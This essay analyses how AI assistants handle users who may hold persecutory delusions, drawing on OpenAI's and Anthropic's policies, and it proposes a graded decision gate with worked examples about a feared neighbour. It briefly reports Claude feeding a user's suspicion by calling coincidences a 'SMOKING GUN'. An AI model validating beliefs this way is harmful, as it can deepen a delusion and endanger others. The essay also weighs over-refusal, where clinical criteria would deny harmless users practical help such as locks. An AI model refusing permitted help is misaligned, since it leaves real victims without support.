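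OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five core values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the reorganised text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines are the same, and in one of them OpenAI promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Under the new text, a model can point out that a user might regret an angry email, but should leave the decision to the user.

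Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The newscaster example in the 2025 version has the same weakness, because nobody needs to investigate whether newscasters read minds. A belief that a neighbour has a key is a harder case because it could be true.

The 2026 version also covers how a model uses earlier conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model should separate what the user said from what it inferred, and should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive. So if a model once guessed that a user was paranoid, it should not treat that guess as a fact when he later reports a break-in.

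Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can help with others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little with the answer. Clear signs of ill intent can also justify withholding help Claude would otherwise give. Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter users and to consider their long-term well-being, but this guidance addresses delusions less directly than OpenAI's rule does.

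Suppose 1,000 people ask how to fit a stronger lock. One of them may be planning to hurt a neighbour, but a lock won't help him do it. If 1,000 people ask when a particular neighbour is home alone, perhaps only a few mean harm, but the answer would give those few the information they need. Most of the others could manage with different help, such as advice on avoiding the neighbour. An assistant can weigh both requests this way without knowing which senders are deluded.

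### Ending chats and calling the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further restrictions, to begin within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. It will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users under 18 will get less practical information about weapons.

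Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A year earlier, OpenAI had told its models never to quit a conversation about mental health. If a man tells ChatGPT that he is terrified of his neighbour and thinks about hurting him, the conversation is about both violence and mental health. If ChatGPT ends the chat, it can't ask him whether he is suicidal or suggest someone he could call.

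OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline either. Nicholls and colleagues cite a figure of over 900 million ChatGPT users, which would mean roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users that quarter. Nearly all conversations with frightened people therefore involve no referral. The total doesn't distinguish referrals that prevented an attack from those that sent police to someone harmless. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027.

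Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, the company monitors use and may withdraw access from people who break its rules. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them from a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa adds that Anthropic has published no threshold for making such reports.

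American law gives companies a lot of discretion here. A federal law on stored messages allows but does not require communication providers to give message contents to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Under a duty that grew out of the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling, therapists in California must protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot company has a similar one. Since January 2026, another California law has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. It has no equivalent requirement for users who may hurt someone else.

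### A graded gate

The decision process below is an untested proposal based on the clinical and chatbot evidence. The assistant can help, help in a changed form, slow down, or decline. It considers the requested action before the person, because it can read the request but can't examine the user or check their situation in person. It chooses a response by answering five questions.

- Can the step be undone? If the fear passes, the user can take down a camera but may not get back a flat he has given up.
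- Who bears the harm if the belief is false? An unnecessary lock costs the user some money, while an unnecessary attack could kill the neighbour.
- Is there a named target? Someone who fears an unknown group has nobody in particular to follow or attack.
- Is there anger, or talk of having no other way out? Anger has better evidence behind it than fear as a sign of violence, and desperation may also point to suicide.
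- Does the step bring in other people or shut them out? A relative or a landlord can check things that the assistant can't, though some relatives are the source of the danger.

The assistant uses these answers to choose between three responses rather than adding them up as points. If the step can be undone and a mistake would harm only the user, the assistant helps. If the step would harm the user and be hard to undo, the assistant helps with the parts that he can reverse. For the rest, it first deals with his safety today, then suggests that he wait or talk to someone before doing anything final. If the step could harm someone else, the assistant declines to help with the part that affects that person and looks for another way to meet the user's need for protection.

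The assistant considers the user's anger and desperation last. They can be reasons for more care about contact with the supposed persecutor and about anything that someone could use as a weapon. The assistant still helps with a lock or an emergency number however angry or desperate the user is, and it doesn't help him get a weapon just because he sounds calm.

The assistant looks for a reply that would be acceptable whether or not the threat is real, so it doesn't have to settle that question. If no such reply exists, it has to accept some harm to somebody. Under the threshold formula, the assistant asks questions and changes the form of its help much more readily than it declines, because mistakenly refusing can do far more harm than mistakenly asking a question.

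### Eight requests about one neighbour

A man writes that his neighbour enters his flat at night and moves his belongings. Over several weeks he asks for eight kinds of help.

| Request | Response | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|---|
| A log of events | Help in a changed form | "Let's put what you saw in one column and what you think caused it in another. Include the quiet nights too." |
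| New locks | Help | "Choose a lock that you can still open quickly from the inside, and check whether your landlord has to agree." |
| A hidden camera | Help in a changed form | "A camera inside your flat, facing your own door, would record anyone who came in. Who could look at the footage with you?" |
| Moving house | Slow down | "If you feel unsafe tonight, let's find you somewhere to stay. You can decide about the flat later." |
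| Stopping medicine | Decline to plan it | "I won't help plan that, but I can help you tell your prescriber today what is bothering you about it." |
| The neighbour's daily routine | Decline | "I don't help anyone track a private person's movements. I can help you avoid him or report what has happened." |
| A confrontation | Slow down, and decline if he is angry | "Please don't go to his door tonight. I can help you write to the landlord about what you've noticed." |
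| A weapon | Decline | "I won't help with a weapon while you're this afraid of him. Have you had thoughts of hurting yourself or him?" |

### The log, the lock and the camera

The log is useful whether or not the neighbour comes in, because police and landlords may ask for dates. But the assistant could turn it into a case against the neighbour, as Claude did when it called coincidences a "SMOKING GUN." In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI allowed models to reformat sensitive material that a user supplies, as long as they add nothing harmful. A similar rule would suit the log. The assistant can arrange the man's entries but should not rate them as evidence or suggest a motive.

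The assistant should also refuse to add a psychological profile of the neighbour. Bloomberg Government reports that Jane Doe, the plaintiff in the California stalking suit, wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Such a ban would restrict one kind of action, whatever the user believes.

The quiet nights matter because a log of odd events alone can only make the belief stronger. Suppose the man keeps a full log for 30 nights, and he bolts the door from the inside on 20 and forgets on ten. Things seem to have moved on four of the bolted nights and two of the unbolted ones, which is 20% of each. If someone were coming through the door, things should have moved less often on the bolted nights. Thirty nights are too few to prove anything, and he may decide that the neighbour has another way in. But unlike a list of the six bad nights, the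 full log gives him a reason to consider other explanations. The assistant shouldn't ask him to leave the door unbolted as a test, because the intruder may be real.

Freeman describes patients logging signs of safety they noticed during the day. A column for such signs might help a frightened user, although these patients have a therapist to discuss the entries with.

Helping with a lock is the easiest of the eight decisions. Precautions can help keep a persecutory delusion going, but one lock probably adds little, and refusing would leave the man exposed if somebody does have a key. That risk is a stronger reason for caution if he comes back for a third lock in a month. The assistant could then help him check that the first two work and ask how the fear is affecting his life.

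In Freeman's treatment, therapists first tell the patient why his fear is understandable, and then mention the harm it does him, such as exhaustion or lost activities. Next they suggest that it may now be safe enough to do one particular thing, such as visiting a café, and describe what he could gain if that is true. An assistant can borrow the first two steps with little risk. It should be more careful with the third, because it has not heard all the evidence and doesn't know whether the man's flat is safe. It could ask instead whether any place or time of day feels safer than others.

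The man's plan for a camera needs more changes than his plan for a lock. A camera pointed at the neighbour's door could record people who have done nothing, and it may break privacy law. People who film strangers as proof of gang-stalking have provoked real hostility. A camera inside his own flat would mostly film him, but it would also record a real burglar. He could still spend hours searching shadows in the footage, so the assistant should suggest that he decide beforehand what to look for and who will look with him. If he uploads a dark frame and asks whether it shows a figure, the assistant can describe what is visible, but it shouldn't guess who is there or claim to have run a search it can't run.

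### Moving out and stopping medicine

OpenAI's approved reply to the sleepless user included no flights. If an assistant similarly withheld planning help from a man who wants to move out, it could leave him trapped with a neighbour who really is dangerous. Under the gate, the assistant instead divides the request by how easily each step can be reversed. It should help at once with a night at a friend's or in a hotel, but slow down steps that are harder to reverse, such as ending a lease or leaving a job. It might ask whether anyone else knows that he is leaving and what he would do if the same things happened in the new flat.

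A person fleeing a violent partner may need to give up a home quickly and tell very few people. An assistant that applies the fifth question mechanically would get the wrong answer here, because involving the family could reveal where the victim is going. The assistant should let the user choose whom to involve, and could suggest a domestic violence service as well as relatives.

Under the gate, the assistant declines to help plan how to stop a medicine, because stopping some psychiatric drugs suddenly can cause withdrawal effects or bring back the illness. Regular treatment was associated with much lower odds of violent crime in the Chinese court sample, though that study can't show that treatment was the cause. The assistant can still explain known side effects, help the man write down his complaints, and find out how to reach a pharmacist or an out-of-hours doctor. If he may be having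 a dangerous reaction, he needs emergency care, and the assistant should not urge him to take another dose.

It also shouldn't insist that he needs the medicine. The woman whose doctors gave her three antipsychotics for a true belief about her husband would have been right to question them. The 2025 Spec told models not to recommend specific treatments or medication, which makes sense whether the advice would be to take a medicine or to stop it. If he wants to stop because he thinks the tablets are part of the neighbour's plan, the assistant can encourage him to tell his prescriber that too.

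### The routine, the confrontation and the weapon

The request for the neighbour's routine is the first that names a target and whose legitimate uses the assistant can all serve in another way. Looking up a target's movements also resembles the research people do before planned attacks. The man may say he only wants to know when the stairs are safe, and he may mean it. But a request framed as self-protection can hide an intention to attack, as the Gates suit alleges, and a sincerely frightened person may strike first. The assistant doesn't have to work out which is true. If he wants to avoid the neighbour, it can suggest another exit or a friend to walk with him. A real victim who needs court papers delivered can use a professional process server.

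The refusal may prevent very little, since a man who lives next door can watch his neighbour from the window. But by refusing, the assistant avoids turning a vague wish to do something about the neighbour into a plan with a time and a place. The planning experiments suggest that choosing a time and place matters, although none of them concerned violence.

A confrontation is harder to classify, because some neighbours settle disputes by talking. If the man is calm and wants to ask about noise on the landing, the assistant can help him word a short note that accuses nobody. If he wants to go round at midnight with a list of accusations, it should encourage him to wait. Waiting is sensible even if the neighbour is an intruder, because the man could get hurt confronting an intruder alone. The assistant could help him write to the landlord, who can check the locks and ask who has keys. It could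 also help him plan what to do when he next hears a noise, such as phoning his sister before he opens the door.

If he writes that he is furious or that the neighbour must be punished, the assistant should decline to script any meeting. It then needs to talk with him about his anger and ask who could be with him that evening. Delay may be enough to prevent harm if the anger fades, though nobody knows how often it does.

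Under the gate, the assistant declines to help with choosing, buying, carrying or using a weapon. A frightened person could mistake a relative or the caretaker for the intruder, or use the weapon on himself, even if he wants it purely for protection and lives in a country where buying it is legal. Suicidal thoughts were so common in Freeman's patients that the assistant should ask about them even if every message has been about the neighbour. If he already owns a weapon, the assistant can ask whether someone he trusts would keep it for a while. An alarm, a phone by the bed or a night elsewhere would give him some protection without these risks.

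The gate is most likely to be unfair to a real victim here. Somebody with a violent stalker may live an hour from the nearest police station and may have thought carefully about self-defence. The assistant can refer that person to a victims' organisation or a licensed instructor, who can ask questions face to face. This helps them less than a direct answer would, and some people will reasonably resent it.

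### Reading anger, and how refusals sound

Assistants may be poor at recognising emotion in text, since frightened people swear and some angry people write politely. Moore and colleagues' software was often wrong when it flagged replies that accepted a user's anger. This is one reason the gate considers emotion late. A furious man and a calm one get the same answer about the neighbour's routine, so misjudging his mood doesn't change that answer. Mood makes the most difference to the confrontation, where a harmless man would lose some help with a note if the assistant wrongly thought he was angry.

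Explicit statements are better evidence than tone. The MacArthur patients who said they sometimes thought about hurting others were more likely to be violent in the following weeks. The assistant can ask the man directly about such thoughts. OpenAI's 2025 rule against asking about intent covered questions that decide whether to refuse. Here the assistant has already declined to help with the weapon, and the man's answer affects which help it gives next. Some people will lie, and the assistant will sometimes ask harmless people an uncomfortable question.

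A refusal can also reinforce the delusion. A man who thinks that his neighbour has powerful friends may conclude that the chatbot is one of them. Rules about actions help here because the assistant can truthfully tell him, without calling him ill, that it refuses everyone who asks to track a private person. Offering something useful in the same reply may help too, though no study has tested whether any wording makes a deluded person less likely to see a refusal as part of the plot.

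The answer about the weapon is more awkward to explain, since his earlier messages do affect it. Cornelißen reports that, under the 2026 Spec, a model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. The honest explanation is that he has described being terrified of one particular man. To somebody who already feels watched, this may sound as if the assistant keeps a file on him. Hiding the reason would be worse, because he would then be right to think that the assistant was concealing something. It would help to quote his own words and leave out any guess about his mental state.

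All eight requests together are more worrying than any one of them, particularly if they move from locks to weapons within a few days. But a real victim might also ask for the log and the lock first, find that the police do nothing, and then ask about moving or self-defence. If the requests escalate quickly, the assistant should ask what has changed, and not conclude from their order alone that the person asking is dangerous.

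### Refusing everything, helping with everything, or asking a human

Reese and colleagues' criteria count any actionable advice other than a referral against the reply, so an assistant that followed them would refuse almost all practical help. They reason that nobody has shown that language models can give people with psychosis safe and clinically appropriate advice. This is true, but nobody has shown that withholding practical help is safe for them either. The criteria also assume that the user has psychosis, which was correct for the test messages but is something an assistant usually can't know. An assistant that followed the criteria would refuse to help with a lock, whether the user was a real victim or a deluded man who wanted only that help.

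Helping with everything would avoid those refusals and treat adults as able to run their own lives. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's current approach as letting people make foolish choices after a warning. That works well when the consequences fall on the user. But this choice also affects the neighbour, who has not agreed to it, and a frightened man who is losing sleep may want something different next week. An assistant that helped with everything would also give the schedule, the script and the weapon advice to the few people who would use them.

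If 1,000 people with this story each made all eight requests, an assistant using the gate would decline 3,000 of the 8,000 and slow down another 2,000. Nearly all the refusals would go to people who would have harmed nobody. Real users probably ask about locks far more often than weapons, so the true share of refusals should be lower, but nobody has measured it. The gate is worth having only if most of the people refused can use the alternative the assistant offers.

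Human reviewers could consider the whole conversation and might recognise a real threat that software had misclassified, but there are too few of them to check every case. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 560,000 people a week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania would take about 93,000 hours a week, or roughly 2,700 full-time staff. Ten minutes is also very little time to review a conversation that may run to hundreds of messages.

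Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the California stalking suit, a human safety team allegedly reviewed the man's account before restoring it. Reviewers see only the text, so they can't tell any better than the assistant whether a neighbour has a key. And if a man believes that strangers are reading his private messages, sending his chats to a reviewer would make that belief true.

Review makes more sense for a few cases, such as an explicit threat to a named person or a report from somebody who is afraid of a user. Doe's report to OpenAI, for example, contained information about the man's behaviour outside the chat that neither the gate nor ChatGPT could have had. A reviewer can contact the person at risk, ask for more details, and involve the police if the danger seems immediate. The gate would still be needed, because the assistant has to answer the man's next message before anyone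 has read the report.
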